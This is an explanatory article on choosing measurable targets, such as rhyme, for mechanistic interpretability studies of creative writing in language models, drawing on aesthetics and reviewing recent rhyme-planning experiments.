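# Choosing measurable targets for studying how language models write creatively

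## What a mechanistic study needs from the behaviour it explains

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers look for the internal parts that produce an output, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Much of the work on language models has concerned small, precisely defined behaviours, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Writing stories and poems is a much less precisely defined behaviour, so researchers who study it with the same methods must first decide exactly what to explain.

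Take an unfinished couplet:

*The fox came down the hill at night*
*And stopped beneath the yellow ...*

If "light" completes a rhyme and "moon" does not, a few lines of code can score a model's choice of word. Code can't check whether the stanza is good in the same way, and two well-read people may disagree about it.

A study's target is the measurable behaviour it sets out to explain. A proxy is a target that stands in for writing quality, and judged quality is the rating that readers or expert writers give a text under a stated procedure. It is hard to establish whether a given proxy is related to judged quality. An easier question to settle first is whether the study's tools can work on the target at all.

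### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3.0 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable.

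A sampling procedure then picks the next token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A poem of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and each token becomes part of the input for all later rounds.

Most current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same form. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds to this list. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward block, or MLP, uses simple units called neurons to transform what is already at that position. The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the starting encoding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and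 colleagues, 2026). The model computes its logits from the last layer's residual stream.

The numbers at any of these points are called activations, and a component is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron or a direction in activation space. In the couplet, the rhyme with "night" can make "light" more likely only if some attention head carries information forward from the first line, because nothing else in a transformer moves information between positions. A mechanistic study would try to find that head and whatever depends on it.

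### The tools, and what each can establish

The tool that takes the least work is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. One could run a thousand couplets through a model, save the residual stream at the end of each first line, and train a probe to predict the rhyme sound. If the probe succeeds on new couplets, the activations contain information about the sound. The model may not use that information, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, activations can hold information that no later computation uses. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot recover. A flexible probe can also succeed because of its own capacity to learn the labels, so careful studies train a second one on randomly assigned labels and report how much more accurate the real probe is.

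A probe detects only the property that researchers chose to look for. To list what a model represents, researchers use features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a recognisable property of the text. They use features rather than individual neurons because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary of these directions. Its encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero ones. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of too many features at once.

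People, or other language models, then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label is correlational, because it describes where a feature appears but not what would change without it. The set of features an SAE learns is also somewhat arbitrary. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features.

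SAEs describe activations at one point in the network. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the MLP layers with sparse features, each of which reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Researchers can graph, for a single prompt, which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a CLT with 30 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to study how the model plans a rhyme. They treat the graphs as hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a head attended where it did.

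Activation patching gives direct causal evidence, but it needs a contrast pair, two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the property under study. For the couplet, the clean input ends its first line with "night" and the corrupted input ends it with "noon", which changes the rhyming word from "light" to "moon". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted input, and then runs the corrupted input again while replacing one component's activation with the saved clean one. If the output moves back towards "light", that component carried information that affects the choice of rhyme.

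The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "light" minus the logit of "moon", which researchers rescale so that different prompts become comparable:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The patch moved the logit difference by 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0, out of a possible 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, so the score is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

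A head can score 0.75 without doing three quarters of the rhyming, because the activation of a late component already contains the work of earlier ones. A high score may therefore belong to a component that only passes on a finished result. The score also depends on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. When the rhyme needs both of two heads, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one disrupts the rhyme. When either head is enough, restoring one recovers the rhyme, but corrupting only one has no effect.

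They also warn of false positives, in which a patch gets a positive score while carrying no information about rhyme. If a patch damages the model until "light" and "moon" have equal logits, the logit difference rises from −1.0 to 0 and the patch scores 0.25. Checking the two logits separately reveals the false positive.

Researchers ablate a component by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measuring what is lost. With an SAE they can do this to one feature at a time, as Liu and Deng did in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88 to 100% of the pairs they tested, switching off a feature whose weights tied it to a particular token changed that token's logit more than switching off a comparable feature did. Ablation is less selective than patching because it removes everything the activation carried, including the fact that the text is in English. It can also understate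 a component's importance, since backup components sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Steering, by contrast, adds to the model's activations. A common method is to take the average activation over texts that have a property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and add a multiple of the result to the residual stream while the model writes. This appeals to people interested in fiction because its effects show up in whole passages. But even if adding a direction makes stories gloomier, the model may ordinarily produce gloom by a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues also note that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another.

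### Four requirements

These procedures require a target with a number, a contrast pair, a place in the text at which to measure that number, and enough repeatable cases.

The number used to measure the behaviour should respond to small changes, because many components each contribute a little. Accuracy is a poor choice for exploring a model, since it changes only when a patch changes the model's top answer. Probability can misrepresent the size of a component's contribution. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit differences work better because components add their contributions to the residual stream and the logits depend almost linearly on that sum. The choice of measure can change what a study finds. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model,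 on a task where the right answer is the name of the person who receives an object. Scoring by logit difference detected both of the attention heads already known to work against the right answer, while scoring by probability detected only one. The number may also come from inside the model, such as a feature's activation, provided that someone has shown what the feature represents.

A study cannot find components that respond only to what the contrast pair holds constant. The pair "night" and "noon" can reveal components that track which sound the line ended on, but not those that register that the text is verse or that a noun should follow "yellow". Those components behave the same in both runs, so the comparison misses them however much they contribute. The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers behind factual recall in the larger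 GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another subject. They recommend the swap because noise may push the model into states that no real text produces. The two versions in a swap must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other.

The place is the position where researchers read the number, which for the couplet is the last token before the blank. Most methods that trace a chain of components explain the choice of one token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens as an open problem. Studies of more open-ended behaviour tend to adapt to this limit. For example, *Conversations* (2025), which is about steering how models converse, locates the relevant components using sentences that a single token completes.

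A study needs many cases, because the result from a single couplet could be due to a quirk of one word, such as "fox". Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts for the name task and used 145 matched pairs for factual recall. The model also has to show the behaviour by a clear margin in each case. If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator of the score approaches zero and the result can be any size. If the model gets an item wrong, the denominator's sign flips, and the plain formula gives a higher score to a patch that makes the model more wrong. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the denominator for this reason. Even a large and clean set of prompts supports claims only about prompts of the same kind.

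### Where free writing falls short

Ask a model for a short story about a lighthouse keeper and all four requirements fail, though not all equally badly.

A mechanistic study needs a number that measures the behaviour, and creative writing makes one hard to find. A story has thousands of acceptable next words at almost every point, so researchers can't compare a right token with a wrong one. The logit difference between "lamp" and "sea", for example, shows only which of two acceptable words the model favours. Readers can rate the text instead, but they disagree with one another and can only rate it once it is finished. Another option is to study a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this purpose, uses the preferred and rejected texts as the contrast pair and the reward model's single output score as the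 number. But the components such a study identifies belong to the reward model, and the model that wrote the story may work quite differently.

A better and a worse story also make a poor contrast pair. They usually differ in plot, vocabulary and length as well as quality, and any of these differences can produce the result. Patching between them is awkward too, because *reward-lens* copies activations position by position over the positions that both texts have, and the fortieth token of one story may have nothing to do with the fortieth token of the other.

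Researchers also have no obvious token position at which to measure a creative effect. An ending may work because of a detail 600 tokens earlier, so no single position holds the effect. Intervening during generation makes measurement harder. Once a patch changes one sampled word, the model continues from a different text, and after a few sentences the researcher is comparing two stories that share little beyond their opening.

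When a behaviour varies from run to run, a study can, at least in principle, make up for it by paying for more samples and ratings. A model that samples its tokens writes a different story each time it gets the same prompt, so the effect of an intervention has to be distinguished from that variation. Suppose that ratings of stories from one prompt have a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, and that ablating a certain head lowers the average by 0.2. Detecting the drop (at 5% significance and 80% power) takes about 400 stories with the head intact and 400 without it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each of them once would take more than 50,000 rated stories. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but it also yields a story that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. For the couplet, the same test needs no human readers and takes one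 run per head for each prompt, plus the clean and corrupted runs.

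## How to judge a candidate target before using it

Because free writing fails the four requirements, researchers look for smaller targets that meet them, such as whether a couplet rhymes or whether a character who has left the room stays out of it. Using one of these as a proxy for quality assumes that good writing has parts that can be measured one at a time. Philosophers of art debated this assumption long before language models existed, and their arguments affect how a study should be designed.

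### Does good writing have measurable parts?

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that artistic value has general criteria, at least in a loose sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics* recounts that he made a long historical study of the reasons critics give for their verdicts and defended three general criteria: unity, complexity and intensity. He added special criteria for particular styles. Humour, for example, counts in a work's favour, but other qualities may still make the work bad on the whole. In Beardsley's theory, a work has value because it can give people an aesthetic experience, and the criteria matter because they contribute to that experience. A doctoral dissertation, *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989), accepts this account of value but denies that unity, complexity and intensity are the only features that produce the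 experience.

If Beardsley was right, studying sub-skills makes sense. Someone who explains how a model keeps a story unified has explained something that counts in the story's favour, even though a unified story can still be dull. However, unity can't be counted directly. A program can count how many of the names on the first page reappear on the last, and a researcher may treat a high count as a sign of unity, but this measure wouldn't separate a unified story from the minutes of a council meeting, which would also score well.

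The philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* that no rule leads from plain facts about a work to qualities such as unity. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can confirm that a novel has many characters. Seeing that a poem is tightly knit, or that a character never comes to life, takes what Sibley called taste, meaning an ability to notice such things, not a personal liking. He agreed that these qualities depend on plain features of the work, which a good critic can point out, but he held that no list of such features, however long, obliges anyone to grant that the quality is there.

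Sibley compared "intelligent" with "delicate". Being good at chess counts towards a person's intelligence and never against it, and with enough such facts, nobody can deny that the person is intelligent. Pale colours and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but a vase that has them may be merely insipid. Some features can even have opposite effects. In Sibley's example, regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

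He did accept that plain facts can rule a quality out. A painting whose colours are all pale pastels can't be garish. Something similar seems to hold in fiction. If the gardener dies on page two and pours the tea on page three, with no explanation, the plot is not tightly knit, but a story that avoids this contradiction may have no other merit. Some proxies may therefore be better for detecting bad writing than for recognising good writing.

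Sibley also imagined a man who lacks taste, hides the fact, and works out rules from careful observation. He would often say the right thing, but a slight change in an object could upset his calculations without warning. Similarly, an automatic score for writing may match readers' opinions across thousands of ordinary stories and fail on an altered one, and mechanistic studies routinely alter texts. If a researcher steers a model towards a high score, the resulting stories may be unlike any used to compare the score with readers' opinions, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison on the steered stories.

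Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes a later paper in which Sibley accepted grace, balance and comedy as general criteria of merit, even though a comic element may spoil a particular work. He continued to reject any rule for inferring grace or balance from plain facts about a work. An automatic proxy needs such a rule, so his argument counts against it even if Beardsley's criteria are sound.

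Other philosophers have tried to defend some kind of rule. Stephen Davies proposed rules that hold only within a type of work, such as the Hollywood Western, and John Bender proposed rules that state tendencies, such as that a certain property tends to make works better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Davies that nobody has shown that the exceptions disappear within a type, and to Bender that critics who know a work at first hand don't give their verdicts as probabilities. Bender's version is enough for a researcher, since a correlation is only a tendency. An objection that is harder to answer is that people can learn such a rule only from works they have already judged to be good, so the rule is no sounder than those judgements. For example, if a panel of raters consistently favours long stories, a proxy that rewards length will look like a good one.

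Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) argues that a work's aesthetic qualities can't be judged by examining the work alone. Walton imagined a kind of artwork called a guernica, which has the colours and shapes of Picasso's painting *Guernica* on a surface that bulges from the wall like a relief map. Picasso's flat original is violent and dynamic when people see it as a painting, but someone who saw it as a guernica would find it cold and lifeless, or perhaps restful. Walton concluded that a work really has the qualities it appears to have when seen in the category it belongs to. The right category depends on things like what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised.

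Researchers studying a language model should test a target within a single genre. A heavy rhyme that suits a limerick may ruin an elegy, so a correlation between rhyme and ratings across a mixed collection of poems may be wrong for both. The prompt should state the genre, and the raters should know it. Contrast pairs need a check too, because an edit can accidentally change a text's category. For example, a reader may take a couplet without its rhyme for free verse and judge it by different expectations.

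Walton's argument also casts doubt on the idea that the right statistic could measure quality from the text alone. In *Calibrated Surprise*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that any difference in quality must lie in the text's statistical structure, since otherwise two texts with identical content could differ in quality, which they call absurd. On Walton's view, two such texts could differ in quality, because the same sentences might be a dull news report or a very good parody of one. Zou and Xu tie their probabilities to an ideal reader, who could presumably tell the report from the parody, but that reader would need information from outside the text.

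### Why a part can still be worth explaining

A part of a poem, such as its metre, can be worth explaining even if no combination of parts guarantees quality. Sibley argues that critics can be right to explain a poem's strength by how the poet handles the metre, even though another poem in the same metre is weak. So if a model writes a strong poem, describing how it handles metre helps explain the poem's strength. A study of rhyme can also be interesting whatever readers think of the verse, for instance if it shows how far ahead a model prepares a word.

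Zou and Xu object that scoring a text on separate dimensions loses the judgement of the whole, and they cite work in which language models agreed with human experts more closely on overall evaluations than on separate dimensions. This is a good argument against using the sum of sub-scores as a measure of quality. It doesn't apply to a study meant to explain only rhyme, as long as the title and abstract are also limited to rhyme.

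### Creativity needs two measures

Some studies target creativity instead of quality. A standard definition in psychology, set out by Runco and Jaeger (2012), is that a creative thing is both novel and appropriate. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to fiction and splits appropriateness into two requirements, that a phrase make sense on its own and that it fit its context.

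Nonsense scores well on any measure of novelty alone. Zou and Xu point out that gibberish can have very high entropy, meaning its next symbol is very hard to predict. Measuring only appropriateness gives clichés high scores, because they usually make perfect sense where they appear.

N-gram novelty measures how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a reference corpus, usually the model's training data. Saakyan and colleagues give examples where it differs from creativity. The phrase "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear" may be new to the corpus, but it makes little sense. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" has low n-gram novelty, but an expert writer judged it creative in its passage, partly because of what it foreshadows. Experts in the study judged only about 9% of the expressions with the highest n-gram novelty to be creative.

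A study of creativity should therefore report separate scores for novelty and appropriateness, because an intervention that raises one may lower the other. Averaging the scores can hide this. On scales from 0 to 1, a nonsense phrase with a novelty of 1 and an appropriateness of 0 averages 0.5, the same as a phrase that scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying the scores gives 0 for the nonsense phrase and 0.25 for the other, which is closer to the definition of creativity as requiring both novelty and appropriateness.

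### Six criteria

The tools require a number, a contrast pair, a place in the text and enough cases in which the model succeeds. If the target is also meant to stand in for quality, it has to be hard to meet through shortcuts and have some connection with what readers think. Researchers can apply these six criteria before they examine the model's internals.

A target is scorable without dispute if two people who follow the same written rule reach the same score. Syllable count meets this standard, but whether an ending feels earned does not. People may count the syllables in a few words, such as "fire", differently, but the rule can settle these cases by naming a dictionary. A simple check is to have two people score fifty texts independently and then look at every disagreement.

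A minimal edit to the text should change the target's score and leave nearly everything else the same. If Anna puts the key in the drawer, changing "drawer" to "vase" changes where the key is for the rest of the scene and does little else, so tracking an object's location passes this test. Suspense fails it because a writer usually has to rewrite a whole scene to make it less suspenseful.

The target should also be localisable, meaning that a researcher can point to the tokens where it occurs. In the key example, it occurs at the word that completes "Anna took the key out of the". Diversity, which is how much a model's stories differ from one another, is not localisable because it is a property of a set of stories and has no position in any one of them.

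A target can be within one model's ability and beyond another's. This often limits the choice of target, since small open models are the easiest to study and usually the worst at writing. Rhyming couplets are a suitable target for a model that rhymes in 180 of 200 new couplets, as long as it produces the same final words much less often when the first line calls for a different rhyme. A sestina (a poem of 39 lines that reuses six end-words in a fixed order) is too hard for a model that writes a correct one once in fifty attempts. Throwing away the failures doesn't help, because a single success may be luck.

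Before researchers trust a score, they should try to get a high one by cheating. A rhyme checker that compares only final sounds gives full marks to a poem in which every line ends with "night", so the rule must also exclude repeated words. A test of object tracking fails if the answer is always the last place mentioned in the text, because a model can then succeed by copying. Researchers will probably find the components that do the copying and describe them as tracking objects. The test is better if the last place is the wrong answer in half of the items, because copying then gets only half of them right.

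Finally, the target should be related to how readers judge quality, in the genre under study and for the kind of text the study will produce. It passes if readers who don't know the scores tend to prefer high-scoring texts to low-scoring ones of the same length and genre. A count of rare words would fail if readers enjoyed a few rare words but disliked a page full of them, because a higher count wouldn't reliably mean a better text. A study can skip this criterion if it aims only to explain a feature such as rhyme and doesn't use it as a proxy for quality.

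### What a correlation with a proxy proves

Even if a proxy correlates with judged quality and a component's activation correlates with the proxy, it often doesn't follow that the component is related to quality. A short proof shows how wrong that inference can be.

For each text in a collection, let *C* be the component's average activation, *P* the proxy score and *Q* the judged quality. Rescale all three to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the correlation between any two of them is the average of their product. Call the correlation between component and proxy *s*, and the correlation between proxy and quality *r*. Now split *C* and *Q* into the part that a straight line through *P* predicts and a remainder:

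C = sP + C′

Q = rP + Q′

The remainders C′ and Q′ are uncorrelated with *P*, and their variances are 1 − s² and 1 − r². Multiply the two equations and take the average over all texts. The average of P² is 1, and the terms that pair *P* with a remainder average to zero, which leaves:

correlation of C and Q = rs + average of C′Q′

The proxy gives no information about the last term. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size, because the average of a product can't be larger, in either direction, than the square root of the product of the two average squares. The correlation between component and quality therefore lies within

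rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

The correlation reaches the top of this range when Q′ is a positive multiple of C′, and the bottom when Q′ is a negative multiple of C′.

With r = s = 0.5, the middle of the range is 0.25 and the square root is √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.75, so the component's correlation with quality can be anything from −0.5 to 1.0. The low end occurs when Q = P − C, which could describe readers who like rhyme but dislike the awkward words that this component brings in to make a rhyme. The component is then more active in the worse poems, even though it correlates with rhyme and rhyme correlates with quality.

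With r = s = 0.8, the component's correlation with quality can lie anywhere from 0.28 to 1.0 (0.64 ± 0.36), so it must be positive. For positive *r* and *s*, the whole range lies above zero only if r² + s² is greater than 1. If a proxy correlates 0.5 with quality, a component must therefore correlate more than about 0.87 with the proxy to guarantee that the component's correlation with quality is positive.

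Multiplying the two correlations gives the component's correlation with quality only if C′ and Q′ are uncorrelated, meaning that the component is related to quality only through the proxy. Even then, two correlations of 0.5 give a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance in quality.

Studies can conclude less than the formula suggests because they estimate *r* and *s* from samples. A correlation of 0.8 from 50 texts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.88. If both true values were 0.67, the range would start at about −0.10, and the sign would again be uncertain. The two correlations must also come from the same population of texts. A value of *r* from published short stories can't be combined with a value of *s* from a model's couplets.

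The bound covers only correlations across existing texts, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone changes the component. To find that out, researchers have to change it and let readers compare the outputs blind.

### How the candidates compare

The table shows provisional assessments of the targets that researchers use most. Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that a model gave to the token that occurred, so it is high when the token was unexpected. A forking token is one whose choice changes how the rest of the text develops. Entity tracking means keeping track of characters and objects. Ratings are scores that readers, experts or models give to whole texts.

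"Part" means that a target passes in some versions or with extra controls. The ability column assumes short texts and a capable open model. In the last column, "by genre" marks targets whose value depends on the kind of text, "one-sided" marks those that nonsense can satisfy, and "errors only" marks those where failure is a fault but success adds little merit. Coherence gets "likely" because it is close to Beardsley's unity. There is only a weak case that the targets best suited to the tools measure quality. The case is strongest for ratings, but they fail most of the tools' requirements.

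| Target | Scorable | Minimal edit | Localisable | Within ability | Resists shortcuts | Related to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | by genre |
| Metre, length, forbidden letters | yes | part | part | part | part | by genre |
| Surprisal and diversity | yes | part | part | yes | no | one-sided |
| Forking tokens | part | yes | yes | yes | part | unknown |
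| n-gram novelty | yes | part | part | yes | no | one-sided |
| Entity tracking | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | errors only |
| Coherence | part | part | no | part | part | likely |
| Ratings | no | no | no | yes | part | yes |

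## Rhyme as a target

Mechanistic researchers have studied rhyme more closely than any other creative target, mostly for practical reasons. A program can score it with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the pronunciations of about 134,000 English words. Two words rhyme if their sounds match from the last stressed vowel to the end, as in "about" and "shout". Rhyme is also easier to locate than metre because it depends on a single word rather than the whole line. In a couplet, the first line sets the rhyme sound several words before the second line ends, so researchers can test how early a model selects the second line's last word.

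A model can improvise the second line of a couplet, writing word by word and finding a rhyme only when it gets to the end. If it plans instead, it already represents the last word, or at least its sound, while it writes the earlier words, and that representation influences them. Both processes could produce the same couplet, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internals.

The dictionary test for rhyme is strict. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family complete 985 couplets. The version with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rhymed in about 60% of them. The figure rose to about 80% when the researchers also accepted words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". Many poets would accept these rhymes, so a study that counts them as failures underestimates the model.

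### The "rabbit" couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining only when it reached the last word to favour "rabbit".

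Their attribution graph pointed instead to the newline token that ends the first line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had produced any of the second line. The candidate features then helped raise the probability of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

To test this on the model itself, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the injection must have overridden the rhyme.

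The words in the middle of the line also depended on the newline. In a second graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that normally come before a comparison. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

The team tested whether this held beyond one couplet by injecting "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that either their transcoder had no feature for some of the planned words or the model doesn't always plan. The 70% result can't settle this, because it measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes one.

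Both the model and the transcoder are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment. Later studies used open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and mostly used tools that need less compute.

### Decodable at the newline, but rarely used there

*Where's the Plan?*, a workshop paper by Ma and Rui (2026), used probes and patching on the same 14 models from the Qwen3, Google Gemma-3 and Meta Llama-3 families. The probes tested whether the newline contains information about the coming rhyme, and the patches tested whether the model uses that information.

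For the probes, they took 1,200 couplets written by another model, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 of the results to predict the rhyme word, which came on average eight tokens after the newline, and tested it on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, the probe did far better at the newline than at the tokens after it. On ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline's advantage over the next token also grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

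The patching experiments used pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Each patch replaced the newline's activation in one run with the activation from the other, and the model then wrote the next line. If the newline's activation encodes the rhyme, a line that would have ended in a word like "night" should instead end in a word like "appear".

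Patching the newline worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where a patch at layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). In the 13 other models, even replacing the newline's activation at every layer at once produced the other rhyme in at most 7% of lines. These models included Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where probes had easily decoded the rhyme from the newline. Patching the first line's last word switched the rhyme in nearly all the models with more than about 3 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-27B, patches on that word stopped working at around layer 30, about where patches on the newline began to work.

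Ma and Rui traced this handover to attention heads. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the newline to the rhyme word, then replaced the heads' outputs. Replacing any one head, or the top three together, had almost no effect, as one would expect if the remaining heads still supplied the original rhyme. Replacing the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines.

In a stricter version, they changed only the rhyme word's activation, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme switched in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation, so the heads' outputs reproduced 90% of the effect. This is good evidence that a few heads carry most of the rhyme information, but the exact share is uncertain because the results come from five pairs of couplets with 20 samples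 each, and the confidence interval around the 90% extends past 100%.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested smaller models more intensively, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six published cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The tests covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme sound. No combination had more rhyme-related features active at the newline than in the middle of a line.

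He then steered at the newline while the models composed whole lines. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but had no detectable effect on the rhyme at the end of the line. In a typical result, the model followed a line ending in "about" with "Around the beach he soon found out."

A transcoder might lack the right features, so Jacopin's last test didn't rely on them. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the newline's activation from one poem into the other at every layer and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. That line used the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copied activation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

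Gemma does not rhyme reliably on these poems. Without the patch, it produced the expected rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines. If the newline had determined the rhyme, the patch should have redirected a similar number of lines, but it redirected only 11. The newline activations did differ between the two poems in a pair, so they contained some information about the third line's last word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

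Hanna and Ameisen's feature graphs suggest that the larger Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme sound while writing the second line. The models show little sign of a plan when they start that line. Partway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse become active and direct attention heads to the end of the first line, which is marked by end-of-line features. The heads bring the rhyme sound forward, often as one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. These features stay active until the model produces a rhyming word, and then end-of-line features make it stop. A model that works this way does not need to store the rhyme at the newline, because it can retrieve the sound from the first line later.

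### Does the line bend towards its last word?

Researchers distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that later word. They make this distinction because retrieving a sound near the end of a line is hardly planning. In the rabbit couplet, the candidate features at the newline showed both kinds of planning, since they affected "like" as well as "rabbit".

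In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted first lines into ten rhyme families, such as "-ain" and "-ick". For each pair of families, they steered the model by adding the difference between the families' average activations at a single token, either the first line's last word or the newline. Their forward score is the share of 1,000 steered second lines that end in the target family. With steering at the last word, most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they rhyme without steering.

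For the backward score, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. For example, one second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without "trick" and the line before it, nothing indicates that a rhyme is due, so if the model still tends to supply a word ending in "-ick", the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs. Gemma2 9B, for instance, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

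Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion, even though they studied Qwen-3, one of the families that Maar and colleagues tested. They multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the features of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line, and had the model complete each one with the steering still on. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the model had apparently not written the rest of the steered line to prepare for that rhyme.

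The two tests differ in sensitivity. Leaving the steering on pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme whatever the line's wording, which could hide a small advantage of the steered line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test can detect a line that only slightly favours the new rhyme. It may also detect something other than rhyme. Lines ending in "-ain" are often about pain or rain, so the average activation may represent gloom or weather as well as sound, and the topic alone could make "rain" a likely last word. In most models, then, the line probably makes its last word somewhat more likely without being built around it.

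Two more detailed findings fit this reading. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, replacing these two heads' outputs recovered 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on a mid-line choice, such as between "every trick" and "sun and rain". But the heads made a real difference at only a few positions, usually late in the line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted a particular word shortly before it was due. These features occurred in only a small minority of couplets and tended to appear when the rhyme needed a set phrase, such as "in the night".

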